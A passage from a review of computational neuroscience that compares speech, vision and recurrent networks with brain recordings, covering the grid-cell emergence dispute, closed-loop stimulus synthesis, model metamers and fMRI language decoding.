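Speech models might predict activity in language areas because they represent meaning, or only because the sounds of words are correlated with their meanings. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories, and compared three text models with two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Their method was to subtract simple features from a model's activity and see how much of its ability to predict the brain remained:

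1. They described the story at each scan with a set of low-level features, L. Examples are the number of letters, the number of speech sounds, and the energy in each frequency band.
2. They used ridge regression, with weights B, to predict the model's activity, X, from those features.
3. They subtracted the prediction, leaving the residual activity X − LB.
4. They fitted one encoding model to the original activity and another to the residual, and compared their scores on held-out parts of the stories.

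Suppose a unit's activity for each word is twice the number of letters plus a signal about meaning, and a voxel in auditory cortex tracks the number of speech sounds. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so the unit predicts the voxel. Subtracting twice the number of letters from the unit's activity leaves only the signal about meaning. If that signal is unrelated to word length, it doesn't predict the voxel.

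In early auditory cortex, low-level textual features explained almost all of the text models' predictive success. In language areas, the models kept most of their predictive power when such features were removed. Removing information about the number of letters from BERT cut its score there by at most 20%, compared with 80 to 100% in early visual cortex when people were reading. Toneva's example of word length comes from this line of work.

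The speech models showed the opposite pattern. After the subtraction, they still predicted activity in early auditory cortex well, so they contain information that the researchers' long list of features missed. In language areas, their scores fell to chance, both when people listened and when they read. Giving the models up to 64 seconds of speech at a time instead of two made no difference. Oota and colleagues conclude that the speech models lack the kind of meaning the language areas represent.

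The subtraction may remove more than sound. One of the feature sets records which of 858 pairs of neighbouring speech sounds occur, and a few such pairs can nearly identify a short word. This is probably why subtracting this set from BERT reduced its score in language areas by 20 to 40%. But the text models kept enough of their scores to show that the method does not remove all information about meaning. A speech model could still represent some meaning in a form so closely tied to sound that a linear subtraction removes both. The safest conclusion is that a speech model's score in a language area is evidence of shared meaning only if it survives such a control. This weakens the earlier fMRI studies' interpretation of their deeper-layer results, but leaves the match in auditory cortex largely intact.

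*Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in ECoG recordings, using Whisper, HuBERT and a third speech model, WavLM. Simple, interpretable features accounted for most of the models' match with the brain. Those features included grammar and meaning as well as sound, so the result does not imply that the models capture only acoustics. But it suggests that most of the score can be explained without assuming a deep similarity between the models and the brain. One attempt to add the missing meaning to speech models is brain-tuning, as in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024).

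### Individual neurons and feedback

Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, trained a network to predict the activity of more than 3,000 individual neurons in ferrets listening to natural sounds. A few dimensions summarised the network's activity, and these dimensions generalised across animals. Sound categories also became easier to read out in the network's later layers, although its training did not involve categorising sounds. This last result is more informative than the network's accuracy because a network trained on neural responses acquired information useful for a task, which reverses the usual order of goal-driven modelling.

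Most audio networks also lack feedback from later stages to earlier ones, which people may use to follow one voice among several. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* describes networks that store the features of a target voice in memory and amplify matching features in the incoming sound. The networks recognized the target's words about as well as people did and made errors in similar situations. They also predicted two effects of the speakers' positions, which the researchers then confirmed in human listeners. Networks that could amplify features only at early or only at late stages performed worse and behaved less like people.

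*Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* (Tugsbayar et al., 2026) reports that, in networks that combine sight and sound, feedback arranged as in the human brain produced a bias towards vision similar to people's. The feedback also modestly improved learning and robustness. These results concern behaviour, so they don't establish that feedback makes a network's activity more like that of the auditory cortex. Researchers could test this by recording activity in people's auditory cortex while they attend to one of two voices, then comparing it with activity in networks that differ only in whether they have feedback.

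## Whether training alone produces brain-like circuits in movement, decision and navigation

Most comparisons so far test whether a network's activity predicts brain recordings. A stronger claim is that training alone can reproduce a known feature of a brain circuit, such as a type of cell or a pattern of wiring, that nobody built into the network. Testing this claim doesn't require a regression, so the match can't result from a flexible fit. But researchers still choose the architecture, the training objective and the penalties, and they usually know which feature they hope to see. The value of the evidence depends on how many of these choices the result requires.

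### Recurrent networks and their fixed points

Movement, decisions and navigation all depend on what happened a moment ago, so researchers usually model them with recurrent networks. At each time step, the network computes its new state from its previous state and the current input:

h_t = φ(W h_(t−1) + U x_t + b)

Here h is the list of all the units' activations, x is the input, W holds the weights between units, U holds the weights on the input, b is a list of constants and φ is the nonlinearity. The output is usually a weighted sum of the activations.

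To find out how a trained network works, researchers look for its fixed points, which are states that stay the same from one step to the next while the input is constant. The network's state behaves rather like a ball on a landscape. A stable fixed point is the bottom of a bowl, to which the ball returns after a small push. An unstable one is a mountain pass, where a small push sends the ball down one side or the other. A line attractor is a level gutter. A ball pushed up the side rolls back down, but a ball pushed along the gutter stays where it stops. A network with a line attractor can add up evidence because each piece moves the state a little further along the line, and the state stays there.

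Close to a fixed point h*, a table of numbers J approximates the network's behaviour:

h_t − h* ≈ J (h_(t−1) − h*)

A deviation lasts in a direction where J multiplies it by 1, but where J halves it at each step, only about 0.1% remains after ten steps. A line attractor has a multiplier close to 1 along the line and smaller multipliers in every other direction.

### Decisions and movement

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report either their direction or their colour, depending on a cue. The prefrontal neurons carried information about both features in both contexts. This counts against early gating, the idea that the brain blocks the irrelevant feature before it reaches the areas that make the decision. A recurrent network trained on the same task had similar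 activity, and its fixed points formed a line attractor in each context. Relevant evidence moved the network's state along the line, while irrelevant evidence pushed it off the line briefly before it returned to roughly where it had been.

Later networks reproduced other features of prefrontal activity. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021) trained a network that had to remember the rule during a delay. Its units became active in sequence, and many had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of variables. But mixed selectivity is weak evidence that training made the network brain-like, because randomly connected recurrent networks also readily show it (Enel, Procyk and colleagues, 2016, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*).

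In *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution for the production of muscle activity*, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent networks to generate the muscle activity of reaching monkeys. Networks trained with penalties that favoured smooth, simple dynamics developed oscillations much like those in motor cortex. Networks trained without these penalties could also produce the muscle activity but resembled motor cortex less, so the task alone did not determine the solution.

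Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained a single network on 20 laboratory tasks. Groups of units came to specialise in particular operations, and the network reused them across tasks. This specialisation also depended on a design choice, the nonlinearity of the units.

### How many solutions a task allows

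A trained network is a better guide to a brain circuit if few other networks could perform the same task. Theorems by Yamins and Nayebi suggest that hard tasks have few solutions, but most laboratory tasks are simple.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: storing three bits, producing a wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals depending on context. They combined four architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points.

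The geometry of the networks' activity, measured by CKA and a related method, varied considerably with the architecture and the nonlinearity. A trained and an untrained network of the same type could be more alike than two trained networks of different types. The arrangement of fixed points was much more consistent. Three bits have eight possible combinations, and the networks stored them as eight stable fixed points near the corners of a cube. When a new input arrived, unstable fixed points between the corners directed the state to the correct corner.

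This suggests that researchers should compare brains and networks by their dynamics as well as their geometry. But in the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the networks, less than 10% of the total, that did not have the most common number of fixed points. Those networks are the most likely to have learned a different solution, so the similarity is somewhat less universal than it appears.

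Other work has found more varied solutions. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. A network's activity during the training stimuli only partly revealed its class. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, and recommends repeating the training many times to separate robust features from accidents of a single run.

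*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) describes Huang and colleagues' method for measuring this variety. The method compares independently trained networks by their weights, their activity over time, and their errors on inputs not used in training. The errors are especially informative because two networks can produce the same outputs on every familiar trial but make different errors on new inputs.

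### Why trained networks favour line attractors

The training method may also steer networks towards certain solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a simple task in which a network receives one pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. The network can hold the value in something close to a line attractor throughout the delay. Alternatively, it can pass a weak signal along a chain of activity patterns that amplify it, so that the output reaches size z at the end of the delay.

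The line attractor needs the smallest weights. The chain needs large weights but much less total activity, and the activity can fall further as the chain gets longer. In Qian and Pehlevan's model, the total activity of a network of N units can't fall below τ/N, and a suitable chain gets within a constant factor of that limit. However, chains also amplify noise.

Ordinary training from small starting weights produces a line attractor because the training method tends to keep weights small. The brain may be under more pressure than the network to limit its activity or resist noise, so a line attractor in a trained network is weak evidence that the brain uses one, unless brain recordings also show one.

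The same trade-off may explain a puzzling result from premotor cortex, where the activity patterns with the most variance are not the ones that most influence behaviour. In Qian and Pehlevan's simulations, networks that were robust to noise and had moderately low activity reproduced this result best.

### Different mechanisms for the same decision

Recordings are not always enough to identify the mechanism either. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two kinds of model to recordings from monkeys making context-dependent decisions. Models in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics fitted the recordings as well as models in which it subtly changed the inputs.

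A little algebra shows how different mechanisms can lead to the same decision. Let the vector i be the push that a piece of evidence gives to the network's state. Let the vector s describe how the recurrent dynamics turn that push into lasting movement along the line attractor. The lasting effect is the product s · i, and the difference in this effect between two contexts is

Δi · s̄ + ī · Δs

where Δ marks a difference between the contexts and a bar marks their average. Suppose that the evidence has an effect of 2 when it is relevant and 0 when it is not. The input could be (1, 1) in both contexts while s changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1). Or s could stay at (1, 1) while the input changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The decisions would be the same.

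In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan and colleagues (2025) found that animals vary in this way. They trained rats to judge sounds by location or pitch, depending on context. The rats performed about equally well but relied on different mixtures of the mechanisms.

The algebra also shows that a large change in sensory activity can be misleading, because it may not affect the decision. If s̄ is (1, 1), an input change of (3, −3) has a net effect of 3 − 3 = 0. Pagan and colleagues conclude that their data and those of Mante and colleagues are incompatible with early gating but compatible with subtler changes to the inputs. Several other studies support early gating, so its role is still debated.

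*Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained to combine information from several senses also develop different strategies. It points out that most studies treat differences between animals as noise and average them out. If individuals use different mechanisms, averaging can hide them, so it would be better to compare the range of solutions in a population of networks with the range in a group of animals.

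### Grid cells

The biggest dispute about training concerns grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Place cells in the hippocampus fire at one or several locations with no regular pattern. Grid cells are grouped into modules, within which the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Spacing differs between modules, often by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next.

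This arrangement suits path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. If a grid cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell in the module to fire is the one whose lattice lies one step further north, and this rule holds everywhere in the room. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the evidence that grid cells support path integration and find it strong. In one experiment, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells in mice but spared other spatial cells made the mice worse at path integration. The dispute is about whether learning to path-integrate is enough to make a network develop grid cells.

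Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 100 units to output an animal's coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units developed grid-like patterns, and others fired along walls or in bands. The wall units appeared earlier in training than the grid-like units, which is roughly the order in young rats.

The patterns depended on adding noise to the network and penalizing high activity. In square rooms the patterns were square, while those of real grid cells are usually hexagonal. Cueva and Wei suggested that rats might have square grids too if they grew up in a single square room, which experimenters could test.

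Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported hexagonal patterns in a more complex network and concluded that grid-like representations emerge in a generic network trained to path-integrate. But Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that the network's units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. The network also lost track of position when the simulated animal walked beyond the room used in training.

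### A theory of hexagons

Sorscher and colleagues, who had presented an earlier version of their theory in 2019, obtained much more regular hexagons. Their networks learned to output the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. The results depended on the shape of these targets and on whether the units could have negative activity:

| Place-cell targets | Units' activity | Patterns |
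|---|---|---|
| Broad bumps | Positive or negative | Square |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | Positive or negative | Irregular |
| Bumps with an inhibitory surround | Never negative | Hexagonal |

An inhibitory surround is a ring around the place cell's preferred location where the target falls below its baseline. The patterns were the same in three architectures, one of which did not path-integrate.

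The explanation starts with how similar the targets are at different places in the room. When the targets have a surround, their similarity is high for nearby places, negative for places a little further apart and close to zero beyond that. Waves with one particular spacing, running in any direction, reproduce such targets best. Many combinations of these waves work equally well, and the requirement that activity never be negative determines which combination results.

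The ban on negative activity favours hexagonal patterns over square ones. Adding two waves at right angles gives a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2, while adding three waves at 60 degrees to one another gives a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3. The hexagonal pattern has shallower dips relative to its peaks, so units that cannot go below zero can represent it more easily.

The trained networks also worked in some ways like older models that neuroscientists designed by hand. In those models, nearby units excite each other and more distant ones inhibit each other, and the animal's movement shifts the pattern of activity. The connections of individual trained units looked disorderly, but the same arrangement appeared when Sorscher and colleagues sorted the units by firing pattern and averaged their connections.

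### Thousands of networks without grid cells

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, nonlinearities, training methods and targets to test how often grid cells appear. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold. Most networks learned to path-integrate, with errors below 10 centimetres, but few developed grid cells.

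Whether networks developed grid cells depended on their training targets. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple bumps did not develop them. Those that did had targets with an inhibitory surround, almost always a version called the "difference of softmaxes". The earlier papers had described a similar function, the "difference of Gaussians", but their code used the softmax version. Schaeffer and colleagues searched 1,086 runs with difference-of-Gaussians targets close to the softmax version, and only one did better than the softmax networks. Two runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting points did badly.

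Even the successful networks lacked important features of the brain's grid cells. Almost all had only one module, and the width of the targets set its grid spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more realistic by giving the simulated place cells several firing locations of different sizes. The networks still tracked position well, but the grid cells disappeared.

The proportion of networks without grid cells depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it does not estimate how likely evolution was to produce grid cells. The researchers concentrated on settings that had worked before, though, which should have made grid cells more common. Dorrell and Whittington also note that sensitivity to settings does not rule the models out, since the brain could use the right settings. They consider the inhibitory surround the more serious problem, because plain bumps without the surround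 fit real place cells better.

### The reply and what each side has established

The two groups continued the argument in further papers. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism to be about hidden fine-tuning and replied that their theory already covered the results. They also argued that, with the right settings, simple bumps can produce grids, and that the softmax targets work over a range of widths.

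Schaeffer and colleagues tested these points and found that the new code for simple bumps used a different architecture, which randomly switched off half of the units in one layer during training. It produced square lattices, which vanished when the researchers reduced the random switching or changed the training method, although the networks could still path-integrate. The reply covered only target widths of 11 to 13 centimetres. Across widths of 8 to 20 centimetres, grid cells were highly sensitive to the width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

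Part of the dispute is about presentation. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the 2023 theory paper does not mention the special targets in its highlights, summary or introduction. But the short description on its first page calls them essential, and the paper discusses them at length.

Sorscher and colleagues showed that networks with surround-shaped targets and no negative activity tend to develop hexagonal patterns, and their theory explains why. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that path integration alone doesn't produce these patterns, and that the researchers' choice of target sets the spacing. These findings are compatible, and one network in the original experiments supports Schaeffer and colleagues because it developed hexagons without path-integrating. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) go further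 and conclude that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration explains why the lattices of grid cells in the same module are aligned. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated by about 30 degrees. When the same models also have to path-integrate, the lattices line up as they do in a real module. Alignment makes the code less efficient, because cells with aligned lattices all respond alike at the same pairs of places, so it makes sense only if the network also has to update its position.

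Hexagonal patterns can also emerge without surround-shaped targets. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) obtained them by making steps of a given length change the network's activity by the same amount, whatever their direction. Dorrell and Whittington show that a related training objective also favours waves of one spacing, so both approaches may work for much the same reason.

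They know of only two models, including their own, in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in. Both use an objective that stops rewarding the network for separating two places once their representations are different enough. Training then focuses on places whose representations are still too similar, and combining several modules is an efficient way to separate them. With enough neurons, however, place cells are the best code under every objective they tested.

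No trained network has yet reproduced the way the brain seems to update its estimate of the animal's position. Some grid cells fire only when the animal faces a particular direction, and their measured connections are arranged so that they could shift the activity in that direction. In some standard recurrent networks, units with band-like patterns update the position estimate instead, and the network can path-integrate without its grid units. But Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the most grid-like units from their network harmed path integration, so the role of grid units may differ between networks.

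Prediction scores cannot settle these questions, because a model can score highly without having realistic grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues found that their network predicted the activity of 778 entorhinal neurons in rats almost as well as neurons from other rats did. The network of Banino and colleagues did about as well, though its grid units were much less realistic. So did random firing patterns with the same averages and correlations as the recorded neurons.

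### Smell and vision in the fly

Training can also produce wiring like a brain's. In a fly, smell neurons with the same type of receptor send their signals to the same cluster, called a glomerulus. The signals then spread to a much larger layer of neurons, each of which receives input from about seven glomeruli. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, trained networks to classify simulated odours. The networks began with every unit connected to all the units in neighbouring layers, but training produced the glomeruli and the sparse connections, with about seven inputs per unit in the large layer.

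The researchers matched the size of each layer to the fly and allowed only excitatory connections between layers, so the task alone did not produce the wiring. But the training targets were odour categories, which contain no information about glomeruli or the number of inputs per cell. This makes the result more convincing than the appearance of grid cells in networks that depend on specially shaped targets.

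Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built the wiring of 64 cell types into their network using a connectome, a map of neurons and the connections between them. A connectome doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how quickly each cell responds, so the researchers set these properties, 734 numbers in all, by training the network to estimate motion in films. They used no recordings of neural activity for training, yet the network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

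This experiment can't show whether training on a task would produce the fly's wiring, because the wiring was built in from the start. It does suggest that when a task allows many solutions, measured wiring can rule out most of them, leaving far fewer properties for training to determine.

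## Synthesized stimuli and decoding as tests of the models

Researchers usually test encoding models on photographs, films or stories. In photographs and films, a network unit that responds to texture can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. A harder test is to use the model to design a new stimulus that should excite the neuron. A model that relies on texture would produce an image with exaggerated texture, and the neuron would hardly respond.

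Designed stimuli also depend less on the experimenter's guesses. The neuroscientist Binxu Wang, quoted by John (2026) in *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, warns that it is tempting to call a neuron a "cat neuron" because it responds to a picture of a cat. When people choose the test pictures, they may never show the neuron what excites it most.

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes experiments with designed images as causal evidence of the link between networks and brains, but the researchers change only the image. If a neuron responds as predicted, the model is right about which images excite it, though a model with quite different internal steps could make the same prediction.

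### The closed loop

Neuroscientists call these experiments closed-loop because the model's output goes back to the brain that supplied its data:

1. The researchers record responses to a varied set of stimuli.
2. They fit an encoding model to the responses.
3. They search for a stimulus that should produce a chosen response according to the model, usually the strongest possible one.
4. They show this stimulus to the same neurons and compare the response with the prediction.
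5. They can add the new responses to the data, refit the model and start again.

For the search, researchers often use gradient ascent. They start from a random image x and repeatedly change every pixel in the direction that raises the predicted response r:

x ← x + η ∂r/∂x

where η sets the size of each step. They also have to control brightness and contrast, since a neuron may respond more strongly to any image with higher contrast.

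Evolutionary search can find images that strongly excite a neuron without using an encoding model. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round, they showed a monkey 40 pictures and ranked them by how strongly a neuron responded. They kept the lists for the ten best pictures and mixed and randomly altered lists to produce 30 new ones for the next round. The search ran for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours. Because the neuron's responses guide the search, a successful search shows which images excite the neuron but does not test an encoding model.

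### Images that drive visual neurons

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran the loop with gradient ascent in area V1 of five mice. On the first day, they recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse during 5,000 photographs. They trained a network on the responses overnight and optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they compared these images with several alternatives:

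| Comparison image | Neurons that responded more to the optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image of a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

A Gabor patch is a set of blurred stripes at one angle, the pattern that textbooks describe as ideal for V1. Many of the optimised images instead contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. The model therefore led to a new finding, which the recordings confirmed. The last three comparisons come from one mouse, and the researchers had chosen neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well.

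Because Walker and colleagues trained their network on brain recordings, its success supports using networks as instruments more than it supports convergence. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) instead used a network trained to label photographs. The images they synthesized raised activity at V4 sites in macaques above the highest level that natural images had produced. The researchers were less successful at activating one site while keeping others quiet, which is harder because sites with similar preferences respond to the same images. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the team considers the model useful whether or not anyone understands how it works.

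Ponce and colleagues ran 46 evolutionary searches in the IT cortex of six macaques, and responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of them. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 searches, and the synthetic images evoked the stronger response in 24 of these. Searches using one neuron repeatedly produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural pictures, this neuron responded most strongly to the faces and torsos of monkeys. At one of the few sites where natural pictures evoked the stronger response, those pictures showed a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown.

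The choice of generator affects what such a search can find. For *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran a texture generator and an object generator side by side in 154 sessions with two monkeys. A search succeeded if the neuron's firing rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds:

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
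|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The object generator's first images usually excited the neurons more than the first textures did, which left less room for improvement. But its final images excited V1 and V4 neurons less than the final textures did, so the stronger starting images don't explain the difference. In posterior IT, the final images of both kinds were about equally effective. They often shared a small detail, such as a curved brown edge that formed a bird's neck in the object image, although the measured overlap was weak.

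Wang and Ponce ran the same search on the units of image networks, and textures were more effective than object images in every layer, even the one used to classify the object. In posterior IT, object images became more effective, but only about 110 milliseconds after they appeared. The difference may be related to timing, since most vision networks give a single response that does not change over time.

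Researchers have also designed images to activate the human brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images optimised for five visual regions drove fMRI responses in those regions. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* combined an image generator with an encoding model for the same purpose.

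Some studies skip the last step of the loop, testing the model's predictions in real neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used digital twins to screen more than a million images per neuron, and acknowledges its reliance on predicted responses as its main limitation. In defence, it cites earlier experiments that confirmed such predictions in real neurons. Those experiments are reasonable support for using the method to find the image that most strongly activates a neuron, but weaker support for new kinds of claims about how neurons code images.

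### Sentences that drive the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tried the same approach with language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. The team fitted an encoding model to predict the average response of the left side of the language network from GPT2-XL's embedding of each sentence. Its predictions for held-out sentences correlated with the recordings at 0.38, compared with a noise ceiling of 0.56. The team then searched about 1.8 million existing sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences).

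Three new people read these sentences mixed in with the original ones. The drive sentences raised the response by 85.7% compared with the original sentences, and the suppress sentences lowered it by 97.5%. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type, the increase was 12.9% and the decrease was 56.6%. The direction of the effect was the same in both experiments, but its size depends heavily on the experimental design.

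In a smaller test with two people, Tuckute and colleagues used gradients to rewrite random sentences. Sentences rewritten to raise the response increased it by 57%, but sentences rewritten to lower it failed to do so. The team thinks this failure occurred because many of the rewritten sentences read like lists of words, which the encoding model had not encountered in training.

The model also predicted differences in new people's brain responses to individual sentences. The correlation was 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences, and simulations suggested that a perfect model would reach 0.62. Squaring the ratio of these correlations gives about 48% of the explainable variance, although Tuckute and colleagues describe the model as capturing most of it. For the original 1,000 sentences alone, the figure is about 59%.

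This is impressive control over a part of the brain involved in abstract processing, but the model had to predict only one number per sentence. That number depended strongly on how surprising and how well formed the sentence was. For example, "We were sitting on the couch" was a suppress sentence, and "Turin loves me not, nor will" was a drive sentence. A model could do well by tracking how unusual a sentence is, even if it represented the meaning quite differently from the brain.

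### Models with equal scores but unequal control

The same method can distinguish models that ordinary benchmarks can't. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of the image network ResNet-50 that had ordinary training with one that had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes chosen to make it fail. Encoding models based on the two versions predicted responses to photographs about equally well in face-selective parts of macaque IT.

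The researchers then used a technique called feature accentuation. Starting from a photograph, they altered it in the direction that changed a model's predicted response, and produced a series of 11 versions that should make the neurons fire progressively more. They did this for ten photographs with each model and showed the results to the monkey the next day. If a model is right, firing should rise steadily along the series. The average correlations between predicted and recorded responses were:

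| Monkey | Adversarially trained network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The adversarially trained network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed local textures such as hair and fur. The team also created "controversial" images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), which describes a similar comparison, reports that images designed to raise only the standard network's prediction reduced firing.

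These results come from the five most reliable sites in each monkey, all in face-selective regions, where contours may matter more than elsewhere in IT. The pattern is more convincing in light of a larger experiment that Wang (2025) describes in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, with recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT in five macaques and encoding models based on ten networks. Most of the networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones were consistently good at controlling the neurons. This held for both ResNets and vision transformers.

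These results rebut one part of the sceptics' argument and support another. A network trained only on a task can correctly identify which features drive a neuron, but its score on photographs does not show whether it has done so.

### Stimuli that only a model recognises

Other designed stimuli test which differences between images a model ignores. A good model has to ignore some, because recognising an object requires responding similarly to many different images of it. If the model resembles human vision, it should ignore only differences that don't affect what people recognise.

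Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this by creating "model metamers", stimuli that differ physically but produce nearly the same activity in a model. They took a photograph x₀ and recorded the activity f(x₀) at one stage of a network. Then they started from an image of random noise, x, and adjusted its pixels to minimise

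‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖f(x₀)‖

Once a metamer's activity matches the photograph's at one stage of a feedforward network, it also matches at every later stage, so the network classifies both images the same way. Metamers from early stages look much like the original photograph. Researchers test whether people can still recognise those from late stages.

People generally couldn't recognise the metamers. When they had to choose among 16 categories, they performed close to chance on metamers from the last stages of ten standard image networks. Many of these images looked like noise. Four of the first five networks ranked in the top 11 on a neural benchmark at the time, including the top two. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words failed in the same way, as did networks that learned without labels.

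An encoding model based on such a late stage must predict the same brain response to a photograph of a dog and to a noise-like metamer of that photograph. If a brain area responds differently to the two, the model is wrong about that area, however well it predicts responses to photographs. Feather and colleagues tested recognition and did not record from the brain, so their experiment does not show which areas, if any, respond differently.

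A model that shares the brain's computation should be right about unusual inputs, including metamers that nobody encounters outside a laboratory. Failures on these images matter little if the purpose is only to predict responses to ordinary scenes. The metamers were also often unrecognisable to other networks, and how well those networks recognised them was a good predictor of whether people could. The networks therefore seem to share what the task requires but differ in what else they ignore. This fits a limited form of the convergence view, in which the task constrains only part of the solution.

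### What robust training changes

In ordinary training, a network minimises its error on each training image x. In adversarial training, it minimises its error on the worst small change to that image:

minimise over the weights: the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(x + δ) ]

Here δ is the change to the pixels and ε is the largest change allowed. A network can't meet this objective by relying on faint patterns that a tiny change would erase.

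Encoding models based on standard networks can be very sensitive to image changes too small for people to see. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) showed this in models of human brain areas that respond to faces, places and bodies, where such changes could greatly alter the predicted response. Ordinary test images rarely reveal this sensitivity, which helps explain why models that score equally well on photographs can differ in how well they can be used to control brain responses.

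But more robust networks are not always more similar to the brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, searched for small image changes that disrupt the activity of neurons in monkeys, and concluded that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as those neurons. Feather and colleagues found that some changes to training or architecture made metamers more recognisable, but late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural stimuli for every model. A network's resistance to adversarial images did not reliably indicate how recognisable its metamers were.

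### Decoding language

Decoding reverses the usual direction of an encoding model: the researcher starts with brain activity and tries to recover the stimulus. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) decoded stories from fMRI. Each scan covers several words, so the recordings alone are too slow to identify every word. Their decoder used a language model to propose possible continuations of a text and an encoding model to predict the brain activity that each would produce. It kept the candidates whose predictions best matched the recording. In terms of Bayes' rule,

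P(words | brain) ∝ P(brain | words) × P(words)

The encoding model supplies the first factor on the right, and the language model supplies the second, the prior. The decoder recovered the gist of a story better than its exact words. It also produced descriptions of silent films, which suggests that it relied on meaning as well as sound.

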